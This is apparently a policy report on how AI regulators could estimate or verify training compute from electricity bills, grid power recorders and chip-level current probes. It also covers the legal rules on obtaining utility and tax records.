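The same figures give an energy use of 3.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Energy use rises in proportion to the number of operations, so a 90-day run of 10²⁵ operations needs 3,250 chips, 4.9 MW and 10.5 GWh, a tenth of what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs over the same period.

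Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s works out to 1 kilowatt per chip, which lowers the estimate for the larger run to 70 GWh. The 1.5-kilowatt figure is higher partly because it covers the power a site must be able to supply, while a bill reflects average use. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

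The power per chip in one published training run falls between the two figures. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that training the base version of Olmo 3 32B, an open language model, took 1,120,912 H100-hours and about 1.5 GWh, or 1.35 kilowatts per chip. A regulator who knew only the energy and assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip would have underestimated the chip-hours by 10 percent. The test isn't fully independent, because the researchers estimated the site's energy by multiplying the chips' own consumption by 1.74 and 1.2.

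Those factors imply that each chip drew about 92 percent of its rated power, above the usual range of 60 to 80 percent given in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026). Later stages of training used less power, about 1 kilowatt per chip to turn the base model into a reasoning model and 0.8 to turn it into an ordinary assistant. If reinforcement learning makes up much of a run, a regulator who assumes 1.5 kilowatts may undercount the chip-hours by a third or more.

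### The same run on a 2026 chip

Rubin is Nvidia's current generation of accelerators. Nvidia's design for a 100 MW site has 40,000 of them, so each accounts for 2.5 kilowatts. A Rubin's peak speed in the 16-bit format is 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about four times that of an H100.

The number format affects the estimate even more. A format with fewer bits stores numbers less precisely but lets the chip process more of them per second. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while a Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts operations equally in every format, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can reach the EU threshold with much less electricity.

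The table shows runs of 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

| Chip and format | Chips for 10²⁶ operations | Load | Energy for 10²⁶ | Energy for 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 32,500 | 49 MW | 105 GWh | 10.5 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 16,200 | 24 MW | 53 GWh | 5.3 GWh |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 8,000 | 20 MW | 43 GWh | 4.3 GWh |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1,800 | 4.6 MW | 9.9 GWh | 1.0 GWh |

A regulator that relies on large-load registers could miss the sites in the last row. A site drawing 4.6 MW is far below the 20 MW at which NERC proposes to register computing sites, and 9.9 GWh a year is well below the 45 GWh that lets a customer file its own electricity tax return in Ohio. The smaller run needs only about 180 Rubin chips. They fit in three racks and draw less than 500 kilowatts, so a site that held nothing else would not have to report even under the EU's data center rules.

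The 8-bit figures may be optimistic. EPRI cautions that lower precision can make training less effective or reduce utilization, which could offset some of the gain in speed. Even at 20 percent utilization, the larger run would use only 20 GWh and draw about 9 MW, so a regulator that ignored every site using less than 70 GWh a year would miss it.

Developers of the most advanced models will probably continue to use far larger sites, because they want to train models with well over 10²⁶ operations. Electricity records will be less useful for finding a developer that only just crosses a threshold. Its site will become harder to pick out with each new generation of chips, unless lawmakers raise the threshold.

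### From a bill back to operations

To estimate the operations from a bill, the regulator rearranges the formula:

C = E × H × U ÷ p

Suppose a site's bill shows 36 GWh for a 30-day month, which is an average load of 50 MW. The regulator suspects that one training run used all of this electricity but doesn't know which chips the site contains.

| Chip and format | Operations at 30% utilization | Operations at 40% utilization |
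|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| H100, 8-bit | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is 14 times the lowest. All the estimates exceed the EU threshold, so a European regulator would have reason to ask questions whichever chips were used, but an American regulator with a threshold of 10²⁶ couldn't tell from the bill whether the month's computing had reached it.

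Utilization is the smallest source of error in this estimate. Assuming 40 percent instead of 30 raises the estimate by a third, and the real error may be smaller because a chip that spends more time waiting also tends to draw less power. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) tests the link between utilization and power against measurements on real hardware, for training limited by the chips' arithmetic speed.

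Property tax returns and invoices can resolve much of the uncertainty about which chips a site uses, since even a purchase date narrows the possibilities. Epoch AI, an outside observer, makes a similar inference when it doesn't know a site's chips. It looks at which chips the owner had bought and assumes they went into use about three months after the sale.

Epoch AI also has to estimate the power, often by counting the fans on cooling equipment in satellite images. It expects its estimates of the power available for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch's cooling model once produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooler for another. A regulator with the utility's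 readings avoids those errors, but still has to subtract any electricity used by other tenants or for other work.

No tax or utility record gives the number format. If a regulator knows that the chips are H100s, the estimate still ranges from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 6.8 × 10²⁵, a factor of 2.7. For the newer Rubin chips, it ranges from 6.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁶, a factor of almost 6. Knowing the chip helps less with Rubin because a change of format affects its speed much more than the H100's.

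The legal definition of a training run also complicates the estimate. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the computing it used to generate private training data, including data it later threw away. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discarded, and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. Because all of this work uses electricity, possibly at the same site, even a perfect conversion from energy to operations would give the regulator a different total from the one the law requires.

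### Why the energy of an operation varies

So far the estimates assume that the developer's chips are doing ordinary work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked what a power meter can establish about an operator that may be trying to deceive whoever reads it. They describe a chip's power draw with a simple model:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power at a given moment and F is the number of operations per second. P₀ is the overhead, meaning the power that the chip would draw without computing anything. The remaining term, r, is the energy that one more operation costs. If r and P₀ were fixed, anyone with a meter could subtract the overhead, divide by r and read off the rate of computation. But r depends on what the chip is doing:

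- Number format: an operation on longer numbers uses more circuitry.
- Data values: transistors use energy when they switch between 0 and 1, and some values make more of them switch than others.
- Memory: fetching a number from farther away takes more energy.
- Voltage: the energy of each switch rises with the square of the supply voltage.

A faster clock raises a chip's power draw and its number of operations per second in the same proportion, so clock speed does not directly change the energy used per operation. However, chips need a higher voltage to run faster, and the higher voltage increases the energy per operation.

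To find out how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used by an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, as it multiplied large tables of numbers. This multiplication is most of the computation in training a model. Across 60 combinations of format, data values and memory use, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit whole numbers that were all zero to 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times as much, for 32-bit numbers with demanding values.

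Format accounted for most of the difference in energy used per operation. With everything else held constant, it changed energy use by a factor of 13.5, while data values changed it by a factor of 1.9. Memory changed it by only 4 percent, although the researchers expect a much larger effect in work that fetches more data per operation. They couldn't control the computer's clock, so they used a physics-based estimate that voltage could change energy use by a factor of about 1.5.

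If the regulator knows that the work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. These figures are lower than the 3.8 picojoules in the H100 example because they leave out cooling, the rest of the server and much of the time chips spend waiting.

The overhead varied too. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on its state and how recently it had run a heavy workload. After allowing for measurement error, the researchers treated the overhead as uncertain by 41 watts.

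### How much undeclared computation the meter leaves possible

Kimpson and colleagues then consider an inspector who reads a trustworthy meter and has confirmed by other means that the operator's declared work took place in the declared format. They ask how many additional operations the operator could have run without making the total energy look too high.

They add the uncertainty in the energy of the declared work to the uncertainty in the overhead, then divide the sum by the least energy an extra operation could take, which was 0.51 picojoules in their tests. They express the result as a share of the machine's capacity, which is the number of operations it would perform over the whole period at peak speed in the declared format.

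In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity. Its energy use is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules per operation, which could hide undeclared work equal to 0.90 of capacity (0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51). The overhead could hide another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. This undeclared work must also fit into the remaining 58 percent of the period. It can, even though the total exceeds 1, because an 8-bit format runs twice as fast on an A100 as the declared 16-bit format (0.58 × 2 = 1.16).

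An inspector in this position could therefore accept a declaration as consistent with the meter even if the machine had done more undeclared work than it could do in the declared format. The upper bound on undeclared work falls if the inspector knows or assumes more. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Undeclared work the meter can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
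|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under observed operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as a measured piece of a real AI model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work gives the biggest improvement in absolute terms, but the improvement depends on observing the original chip's clock and memory use. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing these is ready for use. Without those observations, re-running the work barely helps, and the bound stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. If they differed by 0.2, as chips from different makers might, the bound would be about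 0.54.

The third row is based on the reasonable assumption that developers won't multiply zeros, which used the least energy in the tests but gains them nothing. The researchers therefore ran part of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, on real text and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. However, they tested only two configurations and don't present the result as a minimum for all useful work.

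Over the 90-day run, the 32,500 H100s have a capacity of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, of which the developer declares 10²⁶. A bound of 1.16 of that capacity would allow another 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Even a bound of 0.059 would allow another 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is more than the EU threshold. This is only an illustration, since the measurements come from a different chip and the study doesn't extend the bound to a whole data center.

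The figure of 1.16 is probably too pessimistic for the A100 under the test conditions. It is based on every uncertain quantity taking its least favorable value at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also uses published peak speeds, and with measured speeds it falls to 0.91. Even so, in one experiment, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity passed the energy check.

Other limits of the study, however, would make an inspector's estimate less certain. The study measured energy with a counter on the chip itself, whereas an inspector would use a meter on the power supply, which would also record cooling and losses in power conversion. An operator free to change the chip's clock speed could produce a wider range of energy use per operation than the tests covered. Three more A100s gave results within 2 to 3 percent of the first, so the figures seem reliable for that model, but nobody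 has repeated the work on an H100 or a Rubin chip. The bound also uses only the total energy over a period. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether changes in power over time can identify training.

### What a regulator can do with only a bill

A regulator with a monthly bill knows less than the inspector in the study, because it hasn't confirmed that the declared work took place or which format was used, and the overhead covers a whole building. The bill is still a good way to check a report from a developer that is trying to be accurate.

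Suppose a developer reports a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, and identifies the site. The regulator would expect the site to have used about 105 GWh. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so anything from 74 to 137 GWh would be consistent with the report even if every other figure were exact. If the site used only 30 GWh, the report must contain a mistake. Perhaps part of the run took place elsewhere, or someone entered the wrong chip. If the site used 250 GWh, the regulator would want to know what the rest was for, but it could easily have been inference.

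An electricity bill is much weaker evidence against a developer that lies. On H100s, 105 GWh is enough for either 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit at 30 percent utilization, which is below the American thresholds, or 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit at 40 percent, which is twice those thresholds. A regulator would need logs, software or witnesses to prove that the developer had understated its run.

A very low bill is stronger evidence, because even a dishonest developer can't make a chip exceed its peak speed. If an H100 ran at peak speed in 8-bit numbers and needed only 1 kilowatt, 10²⁶ operations would still take 14 GWh. A site that contained only H100s and used less than that can't have hosted the whole run, provided the meter recorded all of its power. For Rubin chips at 2.5 kilowatts, the limit is 4 GWh in 8-bit and half that in the 4-bit format that Nvidia also offers for training. These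 limits are much lower than the 70 GWh estimated under ordinary assumptions, so they rule out fewer sites, but they don't depend on what the developer reports about utilization.

A regulator can get a better estimate by asking for chip-hours, because it then doesn't need to know the power per chip or how much of the bill went to other tenants. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours and accelerator type to bill their customers. H100s have built-in counters that track operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. For a developer that rents its chips, the cloud company's invoice is probably the better record, since the company wants to be paid for every hour.

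## Telling training from other work by its power pattern

An electricity bill can show that a site used 250 GWh, but not whether its chips were doing training or inference. A meter that takes more frequent readings could help, because a large training run makes a data center's power draw rise and fall about once a second.

### Why training has a rhythm

A developer splits a large training run across thousands of accelerators. Each works on its own share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The accelerators then exchange results so that they all make the same change, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. They draw close to full power while they compute and much less while they exchange results and wait. Because they do this at the same time, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with each step.

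*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the rhythm at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, with swings of tens of megawatts at a single data center. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled a cycle of about one second in which computing takes 55 to 80 percent of the time and power draw falls by about 30 percent during the exchange.

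Suppose a site's accelerators draw 40 MW for 0.7 seconds, then 28 MW for 0.3 seconds, and repeat. Their average draw is 36.4 MW. Each reading from a 15-minute interval meter covers 900 of these cycles and totals 9.1 MWh. The reading would be the same if the accelerators drew a steady 36.4 MW for inference.

Fast measurements on the grid show a similar rhythm. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describes a year of readings from the Virginia utility Dominion in which power swung about once every 2.5 seconds. Analysis traced the swings to the workload, though they first looked like a grid stability problem. Cheerla discusses them alongside AI training but does not establish that training caused them.

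### Why inference usually lacks one

Inference work arrives when users send requests. The software handles many requests together, but they start and finish at different times, so the group changes at every step and the steps vary in length. Processing a new prompt also causes a short burst of power use at an unpredictable time.

A company serving a popular model runs many copies of it, and they operate independently. If 100 groups of chips each swing by 0.1 MW in step, the site's draw swings by 10 MW. If they swing independently, most of the highs and lows cancel out, and the total would typically vary by only about 1 MW, because the combined variation grows with the square root of the number of groups.

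### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether an outsider could find the training rhythm with a single meter for a whole facility. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the power draw of one using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. One large job used 90 percent of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually for a particular purpose.) The large job was either training or inference, and the detector had to classify it from five minutes of readings.

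The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs without drift, but only 23 percent when the rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and astronomy that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. It has four steps:

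1. Divide the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power swings at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Give each frequency a score, L, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that gives the highest value of V.

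V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ 36

A frequency at which the swings are ten times as strong as the median adds 2.3 points, and each step to a neighboring frequency subtracts 1 point. The path can therefore shift frequency to follow a strong rhythm, but jumping between random peaks adds little to its score. In one example, a site running inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

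With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1 percent of the simulated periods without a large training run, the tracker detected every run whose rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96 percent at the largest drift tested. These rates were within four percentage points of the theoretical best. The tracker also found every run in simulations where the run used only 20 percent of the computing power, which suggests that other tenants in a colocation building wouldn't necessarily hide it. Deliberately disguising the run lowered detection in some cases but required a lot of extra computation.

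A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period would still give a regulator about three false alarms a day from every site, because a day contains 288 such periods. Combining the evidence from successive periods reduces that number. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

### How fast the meter has to be

In these simulations, the meter needed to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the tracker detected only 33 percent of runs.

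Averaging can also hide the rhythm. When a meter reported 20 times a second but averaged each reading over a full second, the tracker detected only 32 percent of runs. A one-second average covers about one whole cycle, so the high and low phases cancel out. A 15-minute billing interval is 1,800 times as long as the half-second maximum, and no software can recover the rhythm from it.

Two readings a second is also a bare minimum. Some meters filter out changes too fast for them to sample properly, and a meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of rhythms.

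| Instrument | Readings | Suitable for the tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval meter | One every 15 minutes | No |
| Control-room telemetry | About one a second | No, it would miss most runs |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 a second | Yes |
| Fault recorder | About 960 a second | Fast enough, but records only around disturbances |

### Recorders that grid operators already use

A phasor measurement unit records voltage and current with precise time stamps, so that engineers can compare distant points on the grid. Cheerla gives its rate as 30 or 60 readings a second, at least 15 times what the tracker requires. The technology isn't new. A draft operating rule from ERCOT (2014) required disturbance recorders in Texas to produce at least 30 samples a second and send them to a central office.

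Fault recorders sample even faster. An older version of the US rules, NERC's *PRC-002-3*, requires 16 samples in each cycle of the alternating current, or 960 a second. But a fault recorder saves data only when an event such as a voltage drop triggers it, so it would normally miss an uneventful training run.

Grid companies have placed their recorders where they help protect the network, which isn't necessarily at a data center. NERC's new standards should change that for the largest sites. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes an August draft that requires a fault recorder and a dynamic disturbance recorder at the main transformer supplying each site. Dynamic disturbance recorders track slower changes in power, including those that help distinguish training from other work. If NERC sets a sampling rate anywhere near ERCOT's 30 samples a second, they will be more than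 fast enough to capture these changes.

The draft covers only sites of at least 50 MW. By the earlier estimate, a site that completed a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s in 90 days would draw about 49 MW, so the draft would not cover it.

The recorders will also take years to arrive. NERC's board adopted its first standards for computing sites on October 26, according to Cheerla, but they aren't yet enforceable. A draft timetable in Wharton's *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (2026) would require monitoring at half of existing sites within three years and at all of them by January 1, 2032.

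Whoever is responsible for a recorder would have to supply its data on request. An AI regulator with the right to request this data could ask for a few five-minute periods each month, chosen at random, instead of a continuous feed. At 30 samples a second, each period would contain only 9,000 readings. The regulator should arrange this before a run starts, because utilities don't routinely archive these measurements for outsiders.

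### Using slower readings from several sites

Some engineers have tried to make do with the readings that control rooms already collect about once a second. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, compare the power at several substations and look for data centers whose loads move together, which might mean that they are working on the same training run. They measure this with a synchronization index. If every pair of substations has the same correlation, r, the index for N substations is:

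Index = (1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N

For three substations, the index is one third when their loads vary independently, two thirds when the correlation is 0.5, and 1 when they move in perfect step. In a simulated grid with three AI data centers, the index clearly separated synchronized periods from normal ones.

The method can't find a training run confined to one site, and a voltage dip that makes several data centers disconnect at once might also raise the index. A more basic problem is that published descriptions of the pattern it looks for conflict. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the exchange of results as a spike in power and expect synchronized episodes to last 10 to 30 seconds, while Ko and Zhu describe a dip that lasts a fraction of a second. Measurements from a few large training sites would probably resolve this conflict, but data center owners rarely publish them.

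### How far to trust the simulations

The same shortage of data limits the tracker's results. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements and say its output resembles public power traces, but they couldn't check it against a full-size facility because power records from such facilities are proprietary. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also notes the lack of real-world data on how data centers' power fluctuates. The inference model is even less well supported, because Kimpson, Baker and Graham haven't compared it with measured power. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the tracker will raise more false alarms.

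A test on one chip can't fill the gap. When the researchers trained a model on a single A100, the chip drew about 370 watts, and the rhythm changed that by only a few watts because there were no other chips to wait for. They plan to measure training on several chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

The simulations also leave out reinforcement learning. Much of that work resembles inference, so the rhythm may disappear for long stretches of a modern training run. The tracker might still detect the run when the developer updates the model, but nobody has tested this.

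### Other work with a similar rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in the power draw, whatever causes it. Some companies dedicate a group of servers to reading prompts, or evaluate a model by running it on a large batch of stored questions. Both kinds of work can repeat the same steps at a steady pace, so either could trigger a false alarm. Scientific simulations that divide a problem among many chips may also trigger one.

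The hardware itself can also cause regular power swings. In the A100 tests, the chip's power controller caused swings at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second. That range includes the 0.4 cycles per second in Dominion's records, though this may be a coincidence. Controllers in separate chips don't act in step, so their effect should be small compared with synchronized training across a large site. Other equipment can cause oscillations too. Cheerla reports that Dominion observed one of almost 15 cycles per second that lasted two hours, which a data center owner traced to its backup power supplies. The tracker would ignore that oscillation because it is too fast.

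A regulator could list the known rhythms at each site and discount alarms that match the list. Physicists make similar lists for instruments that search for gravitational waves. Somebody would need access to the site's equipment to compile the regulator's list.

Even a correct alarm gives little information about a run's size. A run below every compute threshold can have the same rhythm as one of 10²⁶ operations, so the regulator would still need to estimate the total computation from energy use or chip-hours. The alarm is most useful when it contradicts the operator's declaration. If a site registered for inference shows a steady rhythm for three weeks, the regulator has good reason to ask what was running.

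### Batteries that smooth the load

Power swings of tens of megawatts can disrupt the grid, especially if they match a frequency at which distant groups of generators naturally swing against one another, so grid companies have begun to limit them. Southern Company caps a site's swings at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, which covers the usual range for training. California's grid operator, CAISO, is also considering limits (*Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal*, 2026).

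A data center can meet such limits with a battery or other energy storage that charges while the accelerators exchange results and discharges while they compute. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) also lists proposals to even out the power use of the training jobs themselves. Either approach weakens the signal at the utility's meter, even if the owner only wants to comply with grid rules.

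Partial smoothing may not affect detection much. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, removing half of the swing in a narrow band near the training rhythm reduced the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90 percent or more could cut the rate to between 45 and 63 percent. They didn't simulate an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely, but such a store would leave no rhythm for the site's meter to record.

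Grid rules are thus likely to give regulators faster recorders, but also to smooth out the power swings those recorders could detect. As smoothing becomes common, a flat load will be poor evidence that a site isn't training. A regulator could recover the signal by placing a meter between the energy store and the accelerators, or by metering the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Utilities don't normally have meters in either place, and if the store is inside the server racks, the regulator would have to measure even closer to the chips.

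### Measurements at the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, an Nvidia accelerator similar to the H100 but with more memory. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered training and inference on 17 open models, along with 25 kinds of non-AI work, including leaving the chip idle.

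Their software first decided whether the chip was doing AI work, then whether that work was training or inference. It classified 97 percent of recordings correctly, including recordings of models new to it. The clearest sign of training was the step where the chip updated the model's parameters, which doesn't happen in inference. Memory speed probably limits that step, so the chip briefly draws less power. The software performed almost as well with only one in every 256 readings, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

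Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach that needs no examples of training. An inspector records the operator's declared work, then watches for anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a very small language model. In the main test, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds.

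The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the test is little evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt a busy inference service. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm almost continuously.

The method depends heavily on the initial recording. When the recording left out idle periods, the monitor flagged nearly all idle time. In a smaller check, a monitor using recordings from a single day flagged 29 percent of ordinary inference on other days. Some faults in the recording are more dangerous because they make the monitor miss training without raising extra false alarms. An inspector would have to supervise the recording and occasionally run known training on the chip to check that the monitor still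 works.

Kimpson also tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One labeled all the prompt-reading work as training, and the other labeled 2.4 percent of it as training. A classifier that is 97 percent accurate in one laboratory may therefore be less accurate on other workloads, even on the same type of chip.

These probes aren't part of any tax or utility system. An inspector would have to enter the data center and attach them to the hardware, and monitoring every chip at a site with 32,500 accelerators would be expensive. A regulator might instead probe a small random sample after other records had justified a visit. Both studies used one chip working alone, so nobody yet knows how large that sample would need to be or how well the method works when thousands of chips train together.

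## Who may pass these records to an AI regulator

An AI regulator can use a meter reading or a tax return only if its holder may lawfully share it. Lawmakers wrote nearly all the relevant confidentiality rules before anyone proposed regulating AI training. The regulator would often need a legal gateway, which is a statutory provision that lets one public body pass protected data to another for a stated purpose.

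### Subpoenas for electricity records

The United States has no general federal statute on the confidentiality of electricity bills. The main federal limit on government access to them is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily share information with a business usually can't invoke the amendment when the government gets it from the business. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976.

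The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a demand for electricity records in *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012). In late 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) suspected that people at three Alaskan homes were producing drugs. It sent their utility, a cooperative with about 44,000 meters, an administrative subpoena, which is a demand for testimony or documents that an agency issues to help it do its job (Congressional Research Service, *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations*, 2012). The DEA wanted more than 14 months of consumption records, along with names and payment details. The cooperative refused, mainly because its policy was to keep members' records confidential.

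The court sided with the DEA. It asked whether Congress had given the agency authority to investigate, whether the agency had followed the required procedure, and whether the records were relevant to the investigation. The demand also had to be reasonable in scope. Relevance was easy to show because the records didn't have to point to a crime and might even clear the customer. The court cited an earlier case in which electricity at a suspected marijuana grow house cost $251 to $687 a month, while the neighbors' bills averaged $78 to $95. An AI regulator would similarly compare a site's load with its declared use.

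A data center company would have no better claim to privacy than the Alaskan householders. The billing records belong to the utility whoever the customer is, and the Supreme Court has long given companies less privacy than individuals. An AI regulator would find it harder to show that it has legal authority to demand the records. The DEA had a statute that let it subpoena records in drug investigations, and the ruling would not help a regulator that lacked a similar power.

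The regulator might also have to identify the customers whose records it wants. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the subpoena about three Alaskan addresses with an earlier immigration subpoena to the manager of a labor camp where 150 families lived. The earlier subpoena sought records on any undocumented residents without naming them, and the court had quashed it because the immigration statute didn't authorize demands about people the agency couldn't identify. A request for records on every customer above 10 MW looks more like the labor camp subpoena than the Alaskan one.

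Congress can authorize requests for records on unnamed customers, as it has for tax. In 2017 a federal court let the IRS obtain such records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, after the IRS narrowed its demand to accounts with at least $20,000 in one type of transaction in a year. About 14,000 customers met that condition. An AI law could similarly let a regulator request utility records on customers who draw at least a set number of megawatts.

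Confidentiality agreements could make it harder to obtain records about data centers than it was to obtain the records in the Alaska case. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a company's promise of confidentiality might sometimes justify resisting a subpoena, but Golden Valley hadn't shown that it had any such agreements with its customers. Data center developers often sign nondisclosure agreements with utilities, so a new gateway should explicitly override those agreements.

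Judges still disagree about how closely to examine an agency's reasons. In *QueerDoc, PLLC v. USDOJ*, decided in August 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel reversed an order that had quashed a Justice Department administrative subpoena to a telehealth provider. An AI regulator should expect some challenges even where its powers are clear.

### Frequent readings and searches of whole databases

Detailed meter readings raise a privacy problem that monthly bills mostly avoid. Naperville, a city in Illinois, owns its electric utility and installed meters that record each home's use every 15 minutes. The city kept the readings for up to three years, and residents couldn't opt out. A citizens' group sued, arguing that the data showed when people were at home, asleep or eating.

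In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that collecting smart-meter readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment. It doubted that the third-party doctrine applied, because people don't freely choose to share data when the alternative is living without electricity. But it found the search reasonable because utility employees rather than police collected the data, the city promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order, and the meters helped the utility restore power and cut costs.

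The Seventh Circuit warned that its conclusion might change if the city took readings at shorter intervals or made them easier for other officials to obtain. An AI regulator looking for the regular swings in power use that training produces would want easier access and would need at least two readings a second. But the court was concerned about the privacy of the home, and a data center's meter readings don't reveal what people do at home.

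Companies have stronger arguments about trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that if the government broke a legal guarantee to keep Monsanto's pesticide data confidential, it could be taking the company's property and have to pay for it. Data submitted without that guarantee didn't receive this protection. Lawmakers therefore face less legal risk in allowing disclosure of future records than of existing ones.

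Companies must also be able to contest a demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. An AI law that required landlords to show their tenant lists on demand might fail for the same reason.

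State privacy law can be stricter than the Constitution. Sacramento's public utility spent more than a decade helping police search residents' smart meter data for signs of cannabis growing, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs. The police had no prior suspicion of these residents. A California court found in November 2025 that the program violated a state statute on utility data, and entered judgment for two of the plaintiffs in January 2026. The statute has an exception for investigations, but regular searches of whole zip codes didn't qualify.

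The Sacramento ruling could matter to an AI regulator in California, one of the states with a compute threshold. The statute refers to a utility's customers without limiting them to households. If the regulator asked the same utility for a list of all its large, steady loads, a data center company could argue that the request was another search without suspicion. But the statute allows disclosures that another law requires, so California's legislature could remove this objection by adding a clause to an AI law that requires the disclosure.

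Rules for publishing totals would hide data centers' consumption too. Some states have used a "15/15" rule, under which a utility can release a group's combined consumption only if the group has at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15 percent of the total. A 100 MW data center would exceed that share in most groups, so the utility would have to withhold the total. Grid operators have their own confidentiality rules; ERCOT, for example, restricts the release of individual customers' load data.

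### Two laws for one survey

Whether an AI regulator could ever use answers to the proposed Form EIA-872 depends on which law governs them, and EIA has already chosen that law in its notice. Voltgrid News reports that EIA would protect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA), which bars officials from using the data to regulate or prosecute whoever supplied it. EIA could instead have relied on the *Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974*, which gives other agencies much more access.

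| Question | CIPSEA | 1974 act |
|---|---|---|
| What may officials use the data for? | Statistics only | Official use, including law enforcement |
| Can another federal agency see a named company's answers? | For nonstatistical use, only with the company's informed consent and the agency head's approval | Yes, on request |
| Can state agencies? | On the same terms | The act's duty to share covers only federal bodies and courts |
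| Maximum prison term for officials who leak | Five years | One year, under a separate law on trade secrets |

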